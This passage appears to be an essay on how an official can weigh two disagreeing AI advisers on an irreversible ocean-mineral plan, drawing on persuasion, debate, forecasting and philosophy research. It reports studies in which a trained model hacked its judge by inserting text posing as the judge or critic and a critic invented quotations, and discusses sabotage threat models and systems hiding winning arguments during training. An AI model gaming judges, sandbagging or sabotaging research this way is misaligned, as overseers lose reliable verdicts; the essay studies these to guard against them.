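*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

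Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Listeners hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The official's feeling that system A has been honest with her is therefore almost no evidence that it has.

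Each listener heard only one persuader, so these conversations resemble consultancy more than debate. An equally persuasive opponent might cancel much of the effect. The policy questions also had no agreed answer, so the experiments measured how far people moved, not whether they moved toward the truth. But if two systems' persuasion cancels out, the official is left with the view she started with. If one system makes many more claims than the other, she may lean toward it regardless of which is right.

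People's opinions shifted much less when chatbots tried to persuade them during everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the large effects in studies have not carried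 over to the real world.

This result offers the official little reassurance, because she has asked both systems to argue with her and so is closer to the 21-point group. It does suggest that if she has used system A for routine work for a couple of months, any slant in its everyday answers has probably had little effect on her opinion of the minerals.

### Training a system against a critic

If training teaches systems to exploit judges, it might also teach an opponent to expose them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported such a benefit on questions about long texts, but they assigned each debater a side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the system choose its own answer. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which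 one model's verdicts train another.)

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. They used the correct answers only to measure results. The model wrote a solution, then acted as critic and attacked it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the model earned a reward of 0.75 as author and 0.25 as critic. In the comparison version, the judge saw the solution without the critique.

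The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If a judge accepts a correct answers and b incorrect ones, and rejects c correct answers and d incorrect ones, the coefficient is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the incorrect ones scores 0.52. If she later accepts 65 correct and 27 incorrect answers, her score falls to 0.05, although she now accepts 92 of the system's answers instead of 70.

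Something similar happened without the critic. The model's reward kept rising while the judge's reliability fell, and the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. The model learned to insert remarks posing as the judge or the critic, and 30 percent of the way through training it did this in about 90 percent of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues suggest that such tricks spread easily because exploiting the same weakness in a judge works on every question, while mathematical skill varies from one question to the next.

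With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between that and training without a critic. This gain of about two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't fall after its peak, because people who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

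In early runs without a word limit, the critic's criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Even with a word limit, the critic rarely admitted late in training that a solution was correct, despite instructions to do so. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solution's author reply restored accuracy to nearly the stronger judge's level. But Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts, so replies may matter mostly when the judge can't check a criticism itself.

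In one variation that failed, the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The judge was choosing partly on grounds other than correctness. The test included no critic, but it is still a reason for the official not to ask only whether A's proposal or B's seems better.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found that exploitation grew worse. Their system's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues say the model in that study had nearly mastered both solving its easier problems and judging solutions to them before training began. Wells's team also cut the model's reasoning short, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement.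 DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, but its word limit may explain the different result as much as either of these, since DeepMind's own runs without a limit also ended with the critic in control.

The answers improved in both studies. A judge who rejects many good answers can still train a better system if she accepts good answers somewhat more often than bad ones. But the official isn't training a system and needs this one verdict to be right.

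### Explanations and false trust

A system can also mislead a judge simply by explaining itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight AI answers each to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers:

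| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument in favor | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw reasons both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they still accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. It was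 47.3 percent when people saw only the answer and 40.9 percent when they saw reasons on both sides.

People judged 56 percent of answers correctly when they called the model's full reasoning helpful and 67 percent when they called it unhelpful, so feeling that they understood was a poor guide to whether they were right. In this study, one model wrote the reasons on both sides. The official should instead have system B write the case against A's plan, since A has little reason to make that case strong.

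### Safeguards and their costs

She can start by giving both systems equal space, which removes the advantage of sheer volume, but short arguments can still persuade her. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be brief cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 with no detectable loss of persuasive effect. A limit on the number of claims may work better than a word limit, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did in Hackenburg and colleagues' data. Under either limit, B may need only one sentence to allege that the metal is toxic, while A needs a page to show that it isn't, so the official should allow extra space on a point that could decide the dispute.

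The order in which a judge reads the two sides can also matter, and Kenton and colleagues cite research on AI judges that favor an answer because of its position. An AI judge can read the debate twice, once with each system first, and the official can discard any verdict that changes. Human reviewers can't unread the first version, so the official needs two groups of them, which doubles the reading. If most reviewers in each group side with the system they read first, she learns that order probably swayed them, but she still doesn't know which system is right about the ocean.

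Before the debate, she should write down how likely she thinks a collapse is and what evidence would change her mind. If her estimate then rises from 20 percent to 70 without any of that evidence appearing, she should suspect that the presentation persuaded her. But people may cling to an opinion once they have written it down. In one of DeepMind's tests, a critic trained with the correct answers learned to recognize them but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's stubbornness was part of the reason. Waiting before she decides may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The study can't show whether the effect of sound arguments fades more slowly than that of unsound ones.

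Several judges who vote separately can be more accurate than one, as Carro and colleagues' recombined votes suggested. If each of three judges is wrong 30 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 22 percent of the time. If all three fall for the same tricks, the majority is still wrong 30 percent of the time, and the official has paid two more experts without improving accuracy.

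The most useful safeguard is probably to check claims instead of reading summaries of them. A summary by either system is another attempt to persuade, and even a neutral summary leaves out details that a checker needs. The official can pick out the claims that the verdict depends on, remove the systems' names, and ask someone to compare each claim with the original measurement or study. At an hour per claim, checking all 37 claims in one of Hackenburg's conversations would take a working week. Checking also works poorly for forecasts. True claims can still mislead if a system leaves others out, so B should be free to say what is missing.

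Warnings take less effort, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about an AI's persuasive intent reduced the AI's effect by at least 2 points on each of the 60 policy issues tested. But the official already knows that both systems are arguing to win, and more suspicion could make her resist the right argument as well as the wrong one.

### Why one irreversible choice is different

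No combination of these measures will stop every wrong verdict, so it matters how many errors a decision can tolerate. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the company resets everything.

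The argument has four steps. Debate training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low. Finally, so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm. These steps depend on several assumptions:

- The systems did not hold back during training. A system that avoids certain winning arguments never gets rewarded for them, so it can keep them hidden. UK AISI calls the lack of a reliable way to rule this out a major gap.
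- The debate rules prevent obfuscated arguments from winning, and small errors in the sub-claims don't change most conclusions.
- The human judgments at the end of each debate are reliable enough. Random errors are tolerable, but the argument fails if systems can exploit systematic ones.
- The setting is low-stakes, meaning that a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage.

UK AISI makes the last assumption precise by requiring ρ × k to be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its next round of training. If one research decision can destroy at most a millionth of the total value and the company retrains the system after 1,000 decisions, the system can destroy at most a thousandth between rounds of training. In the ocean case, one decision could destroy the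 whole fishery, so the condition fails even when k is 1.

The sketch also covers how many bad actions a disaster would take. Suppose successful sabotage takes 50, and the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1 percent. It will make 10 errors on average, and 50 would be extraordinarily unlikely if the errors were independent. But for the ocean plan, one error is enough to cause a disaster. A low average error rate gives little protection, because a dishonest system could save its rare errors for the decisions that matter most. The official also can't rely on later training to correct the system, since the government may never face this choice again.

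UK AISI acknowledged that the argument fails in high-stakes settings, and did not think existing techniques could make it strong even in low-stakes ones. One of its ideas is to debate many candidate actions before taking any. That might keep the error rate down, but it would only partly solve the problem of a single error that does great harm. The official could lower the stakes by treating a small patch of ocean first, but only if her measurements there over the next few years let her predict problems in year 80.

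## Estimating long-term effects before they arrive

Suppose the official treats a few patches of ocean, leaves others alone, and measures both for three years. She wants to know the fish catch in year 80, but she has only early indicators, such as counts of plankton and young fish. Cancer researchers likewise judge a drug by whether tumors shrink, years before they know whether patients live longer.

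A single indicator seldom captures every way a treatment works, so in *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. An experiment shows how the treatment changes the indicators, but it hasn't run long enough to show the late outcome. Older records contain both the indicators and the late outcome, but no information about the treatment. From the records, an analyst works out the average late outcome that followed each set of early readings. This prediction is the *surrogate index*:

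μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the late outcome, S the early indicators, and X background facts such as the depth of the water. If the experimenter chose the treated patches at random, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in those patches minus the average in the untreated ones. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the treatment's effect on each indicator by that indicator's weight in the records, then adds the results.

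Suppose that after three years the minerals have lowered the survival of young fish by 4 percentage points and raised the amount of plankton by 10 percent. In the records of other fisheries, each percentage point drop in survival is associated with a later loss of 150, and each 1 percent increase in plankton with a later gain of 10. The index then predicts a loss of 4 × 150 − 10 × 10 = 500, which matches system A's forecast. The plan passes because this loss is below 1,064, the limit at a 3 percent discount rate.

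The estimate is correct only under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: apart from the treatment, the treated and untreated patches differ only by chance or in ways the analyst has allowed for. Choosing the patches at random takes care of this.
- *Surrogacy*: the treatment affects the late outcome only through the indicators. If two patches have the same readings and background, knowing which one had the minerals doesn't help to predict its catch in year 80.
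- *Comparability*: the same early readings lead to the same late outcomes in the experiment as in the older records.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program that helped welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. A trial in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. Over those 36 quarters, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to predict that figure using only the early Riverside results and older records. The older records came from 13,725 people at three other sites. For comparison, they also estimated the long-term effect by assuming that the early effect would last.

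| Quarters of data used | Assuming the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index nearly matched the nine-year result. The simpler method gave an estimate almost twice as high, because the program's benefit later faded.

With one quarter of data (the first row), the index was far too low, and an analyst in 1990 would have had no way to tell that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues could tell because they had the nine-year answer. They prove that the data an analyst normally has can't test the assumptions. With the full data, they found that surrogacy held well at six quarters and comparability did not, although the sites differed by only about 1 percentage point. Most of the index's precision comes from these assumptions. Without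 surrogacy, the same six quarters of data allow any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability they allow any effect from −7.6 to +19.4.

Job training was also a favorable case. The indicators included employment in the first six quarters, which is a sixth of the outcome the index had to predict. The forecast covered only six times as long as the data, while the official would be forecasting eighty years from three years of measurements.

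Businesses have had some success over shorter periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by their early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. A company can wait 18 months to check its index against actual results and correct it if it was wrong. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. For the ocean plan, such a library would need data from fisheries that were treated with minerals eighty years ago.

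### When the indicators miss the damage

Suppose some of the metal settles in the seabed, where it does nothing for forty years and then begins to kill the animals that adult fish eat. This adds 1,000 to the loss, bringing the true figure to 1,500, as system B forecast. But young fish and plankton look the same in year 3 as they would without this danger, so the index still gives 500, and the official approves a plan that she should reject.

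Studying more patches or counting more carefully won't help, because the indicators don't measure the process causing the damage. If the missed effect could be any size, the data can't rule out any value for the long-term loss. The official can still make progress if she can put an upper limit on the missed effect. Athey and colleagues show that if the treatment can change the late outcome by at most c among patches with the same readings, a failure of surrogacy makes the index wrong by at most c. If marine biologists can show that metal in the seabed could never add more than 500 to the loss, the total stays below 1,000 and the plan still passes at 3 percent. B then has to argue for a higher limit, which is a narrower dispute than one about the whole ocean.

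B's earlier argument, that fish weakened by heat can't tolerate the metal, is instead a reason to doubt comparability. The older records come from cooler water, where a given survival rate among young fish may have led to a much larger catch than it will in 2100.

An indicator can even improve while the long-term outcome gets worse. Currents rich in nutrients feed both plankton and fish, so the records show large catches wherever plankton is plentiful. But the minerals might feed a kind of plankton that fish can't eat and that crowds out the kind they can. The index would then count the extra plankton as a gain of 100, even though fish would have less to eat. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this the *surrogate paradox* and gives the example of a change to an online service that increases use in the short term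 but drives more people away in the long term.

### Plans chosen for their indicators

The risk grows when a capable system chooses a plan because the plan is expected to produce good readings. Suppose system A considers 10,000 plans. Twenty would protect the fish and produce good readings. Another 60 would harm the fish but still produce good readings, for example because the mineral grains carry the metal below the depth at which the official takes samples. Only 0.6 percent of the plans are misleading, but if A picks at random from the 80 plans with good readings, it has a 75 percent chance of picking a harmful one, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

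In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu study this problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible action and chooses actions that leave the diamond looking safe. One such action might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI may have to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations, but nothing in the video reveals the theft. They ask how to train the AI to report what it knows in such cases.

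The obvious method is to ask the AI many questions that people can answer and reward it for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that an AI could earn full reward either by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two approaches give the same answers whenever the camera shows the truth, which includes every case people can check with the camera alone. They differ when the camera misleads, which is when the official needs an honest answer. Christiano has argued in a talk that solving this problem would achieve much of what is needed to use powerful AI safely, even if the solution covered only cases where there is little doubt about what the AI knows.

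Nobody has a general solution, so the official can't just trust A's answer about whether the metal will reach the fish by some other route. She can let B choose the measurements after A has committed to its plan, so that A can't select a plan to do well on those particular measurements. This protects her only against routes that B has thought of.

### The record of long-range forecasting

If indicators can't settle the question, the official might rely on the systems' judgment about the distant future. There is little evidence on how accurate such judgments are, because someone has to record the forecasts and then wait to see whether they come true. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. Even a precise forecast becomes hard to check if the agency measuring the quantity stops. The official should therefore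 have both systems define a collapse by a number and say who will measure it.

The best direct evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

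On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average score was 0.034 and the others' was 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a significant difference. Error also grew with time about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains why borders move. If so, the official has more reason to trust the systems on how much carbon the minerals will absorb than on how fishing communities will respond to a bad decade.

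The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its faults. It had only 15 weapons specialists across the two years, and they judged roughly one country a minute. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. They also fitted a curve to the results and extended it, which suggests that border forecasts become no better than a constant 50 percent just after 50 years, while the weapons specialists' forecasts would still be better than that after 100. But a constant 50 percent is easy to beat when events are rare. Someone who answered "no change" for every country would have scored about 0.12 on the 25-year weapons questions without knowing anything about them.

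A single disaster could also have reversed the ranking. The weapons specialists thought nuclear war was less likely than the others did, and they scored better because there was no war. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 on that question and the others 0.73, where lower is better. Similarly, a system that always dismisses the risk of a fishery collapse can have an excellent record until the first collapse.

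Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. If the risk of collapse is 2 percent in each decade, independently of the others, the risk over eighty years is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15 percent. Someone who starts from the first decade's 2 percent may estimate only 5 percent.

Forecasts can be wrong even a few years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people, including subject experts and *superforecasters*, who have proven records of accurate prediction. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that superforecasters had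 put the chance of AI reaching the score it did on a mathematics test at 9.3 percent, and experts at 21.4 percent.

The official has to compare two proposals, which may be easier than forecasting the result of each. AI research offers a way to test such comparisons, because experiments soon show which of two ideas works better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed people and models descriptions of paired research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. Leading models of early 2025 did no better than chance either, even when they could look up related papers. A model that the researchers had trained on the results of past comparisons was right 64.4 percent of the time on the ideas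 the experts had judged, and 77 percent on the full test. On unpublished projects, it was right 63.6 percent of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies similar training to much smaller models, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Both studies suggest that judgment about which proposal will work can improve with practice on known results. But experts with years in the field did no better than guessing in Wen and colleagues' study. Neither A nor B can have practiced on ocean plans with known results after eighty years, because no such results exist.

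### Scoring advice when only one option is tried

Waiting would not fully solve the problem either, because the official will only see the result of the option she adopts. System B might estimate that the minerals carry a 10 percent risk of collapse but report 60 percent. If she follows its advice and leaves the water alone, nobody will learn what the minerals would have done, so nobody can penalize the system for its false forecast.

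An expert can sometimes earn more by giving a false forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but gives solar only 1/3. The expert is rewarded for improving the forecast for the option the company chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar. The expert then earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

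Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem. If the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no rule that scores every option the same way can make honest forecasting the best strategy. The known fix is to make the choice partly random. Suppose the official adopts the option she favors 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. She then multiplies the score of the adopted option's forecast by 1/0.95 if she favored that option and by 1/0.05, or 20, if she did not.

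Under the squared-error measure, if someone tests the forecast, B's expected penalty is 0.09 for honestly saying 10 percent and 0.34 for saying 60. Under the repair, the lie is tested only one time in 20 but counts 20 times as much, so lying raises B's average penalty by 0.05 × 20 × 0.25 = 0.25, the same as if the official always spread the minerals. B also gains nothing by steering her choice, because the forecast for each option has the same average weight whichever one she favors.

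Choosing at random is too risky when the choice is irreversible. The official would have to follow the draw, so one time in 20 she would spread the minerals even though she expected them to ruin the fishery. An online shop can show some visitors the worse version of a page because it can switch back the next day, but she can't restore a fishery. She could lower the chance to one in 1,000 and multiply the resulting score by 1,000, but some risk of disaster would remain, and B's score would depend almost entirely on an event that will probably never happen. If B predicted that she would ignore an unlucky draw, it would have no incentive to be honest. Even if she followed the draw, there would be no score for eighty years.

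*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other repairs, such as scoring the systems on outcomes that are known before the decision. Ordinary scoring works for anything the official's choice can't affect, such as next year's water temperature, but a system that forecasts that well may still forecast year 80 badly.

Competition between the systems can also help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) overcomes Othman and Sandholm's result by scoring two or more forecasters against each other in a zero-sum game and adopting whichever option any of them rates highest. If B underrates the better option, A can rate it honestly, the official adopts it, and B loses to A once the outcome is known. In equilibrium, the official gets the best option without any random draws. But this rule favors the more optimistic system. If A is sincerely too optimistic about the minerals, the official spreads them, and A loses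 points only after the fish are gone.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) examines what a decision maker can learn from an expert whose recommendation she always follows. She can reward the expert for recommending the best action and for honestly stating its *expected utility*, its average value by her own standard. If she also strictly rewards an honest report of anything else about the result, such as the probability of one particular outcome, the expert may gain by recommending a worse action. Suppose the best plan has four equally likely outcomes and a bad plan will certainly empty the sea. Under a common rule for scoring predictions, the expert's expected score is 1/4 for recommending the best plan and 1 for recommending the bad one, because the bad plan's outcome is easier to predict.

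The rules that work amount to selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose each share pays £1 for every unit of value the official gets, and the price starts at zero and rises with each share sold. An expert that expects the result to be worth 53 units buys until the price reaches £53, which reveals its estimate. Because it then owns shares, it also profits most if she chooses the best option. She can't use the shares to find out the probability of a collapse, which she needs to know if she has set a limit on it. She could instead give a collapse a very large negative value in her standard, so that the shares lose money if it happens.

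Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when there are several experts, none of them should be able to profit from the project going badly, which restricts how the official can pay a critic. If B made money whenever the adopted plan failed, it might keep quiet about a fatal flaw until she had adopted the plan. The shares also take eighty years to pay out. If she paid on the surrogate index after three years instead, both systems would have a reason to recommend whatever made the young fish and plankton look good.

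### Consequences nobody can trace

The official has so far considered effects only up to year 80, but her choice will have effects for much longer. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that ignorance of such effects undermines *consequentialism*, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, his premises are that actions that influence which people are born have enormous and untraceable effects, and that a great many ordinary actions contribute to these effects. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that if people have no idea what the rest will be, consequences can't guide their choices.

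Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes other people's journeys, and eventually a couple somewhere conceives a different child, whose whole life then counts among the effects. Greaves argues that such effects keep spreading, and that random effects don't cancel out well enough to be ignored. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total will typically be about 80 units from zero, which could easily outweigh the good of helping one person cross a road.

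A person who cannot predict the long-term effects of an action can still choose well on average. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might leaving her at the curb, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. These possibilities therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, so the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. Lenman objects that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities when the evidence favors neither side. The principle can contradict itself. For example, the chance that a book drawn from an unfamiliar shelf is red seems to be one half if the choices are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are all the colors. Greaves answers that the contradiction only rules out applying the principle everywhere. People use it sensibly for coins, and medical statistics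 often depend on something like it.

Greaves thinks there is a real problem in a different kind of case, where there are reasons to expect one option's distant effects to be much better, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. She calls this *complex cluelessness*. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments that this is good and serious arguments that it is bad. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because the two sets of arguments are not symmetrical.

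The ocean plan has the same structure. Removing carbon could give governments time to replace fossil fuels, or it could give them an excuse to delay. Either effect might matter more than the fishery, and the official can't assume they cancel out. Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the official's range for a collapse runs from 2 to 40 percent and, as in an earlier example, the plan is worthwhile only below 10 percent. Adding the minerals is then better at some probabilities in her range, and leaving the water alone is better at others. A liberal rule forbids an option only if another is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both, while a stricter rule forbids an option if another is better at any of them, so it permits neither. Greaves also takes seriously the skeptic's reply that the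 official should just pick one probability and act on it.

Other philosophers dispute how much follows from this. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than doubts about whether we can know the external world should trouble people who believe it exists. Another essay with Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that distant effects can matter even if nobody can track them. Both replies defend a moral theory but don't help the official choose. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case and thinks cluelessness is a worse problem than she allows.

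In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) uses statistical theory to argue that Lenman is too pessimistic. People can have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better, even if they can't trace the consequences of any single act. The official could ask both systems which kinds of choice have usually left later generations better off, and whether keeping a fishery alive is one of them. Their answers would rest on evidence from the past few centuries, so the official would have to judge whether the same patterns will hold in a much warmer century.

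## Judging the systems by track record and consistency

If the official can't judge what A and B tell her about the distant future, she could try to judge the systems themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she has no opinion on the subject that she trusts enough to test them with. He thought novices could sometimes avoid relying on experts blindly, which the philosopher John Hardwig had argued was impossible for laypeople. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

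A novice can seldom check the arguments, because most of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. But she can watch how the dispute goes. If B rebuts every point A makes and A never rebuts B's, B probably knows more. Goldman also counts quick, smooth replies as a weak sign of knowledge, though he warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses are smooth too. This sign is nearly worthless for AI systems. Both of the official's systems answer everything fluently within seconds, and either can always produce some rebuttal, good or bad.

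Agreement from other experts adds weight only if they did not all get their view from the same source. This is hard to establish for systems trained on much the same text. A system's test scores and reports from outside evaluators are the closest it has to credentials. Goldman argues that people trained by a proven expert probably share the expertise. That inference is weaker for a new version of system A, which may be better than the old one on average but worse on questions about fish.

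Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The official should ask who built each system and whether its builders stand to make money from the minerals. But an AI system can be biased even if nobody profits. If the people who rated A's answers during training liked bold plans, it may recommend action too readily.

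Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can check some answers in a field she doesn't understand, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people today can only guess whether it is true, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. No one can check the ocean forecasts this way for eighty years, so the official has to use the systems' records on other questions.

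### Replies to Goldman and a game of chess

Other philosophers doubt that this kind of evidence is enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem, because attempts to solve it won't reliably lead a person from doubt to a better justified judgment. Philosophers also disagree about what an expert is. Goldman's 2001 definition requires many true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions. A later definition, which *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* attributes partly to Goldman himself, requires being able to help laypeople with what they want to know. By the later definition, System A might know more about the ocean than System B and still be the lesser expert if the official can't use what it knows.

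Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when a novice has no good reason to believe that an expert is sincere. This can happen even when the novice has no reason to think the expert is lying, because all the experts may have interests of their own, or the novice may not know which of them do. Guerrero suggests that people are often in this position, and the official certainly is.

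Members of LessWrong tried to simulate this situation with chess. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a weak player, Alex A, faced the chess program Komodo 12 with the help of three advisers. One adviser was honest and two were trying to mislead the player. Someone outside the game had assigned these roles at random. The player was not allowed to watch the advisers play each other first, because the game was meant to represent a decision that allows no trial run.

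One game with one player can't show how often weak players find the honest adviser. The game was also easier than the official's problem in that a chess player sees how earlier suggestions turned out and can start to trust whoever made the good ones. A reader therefore proposed testing a single move that strong players agree on but weak players find unclear. That would be closer to the ocean decision, which the official makes only once.

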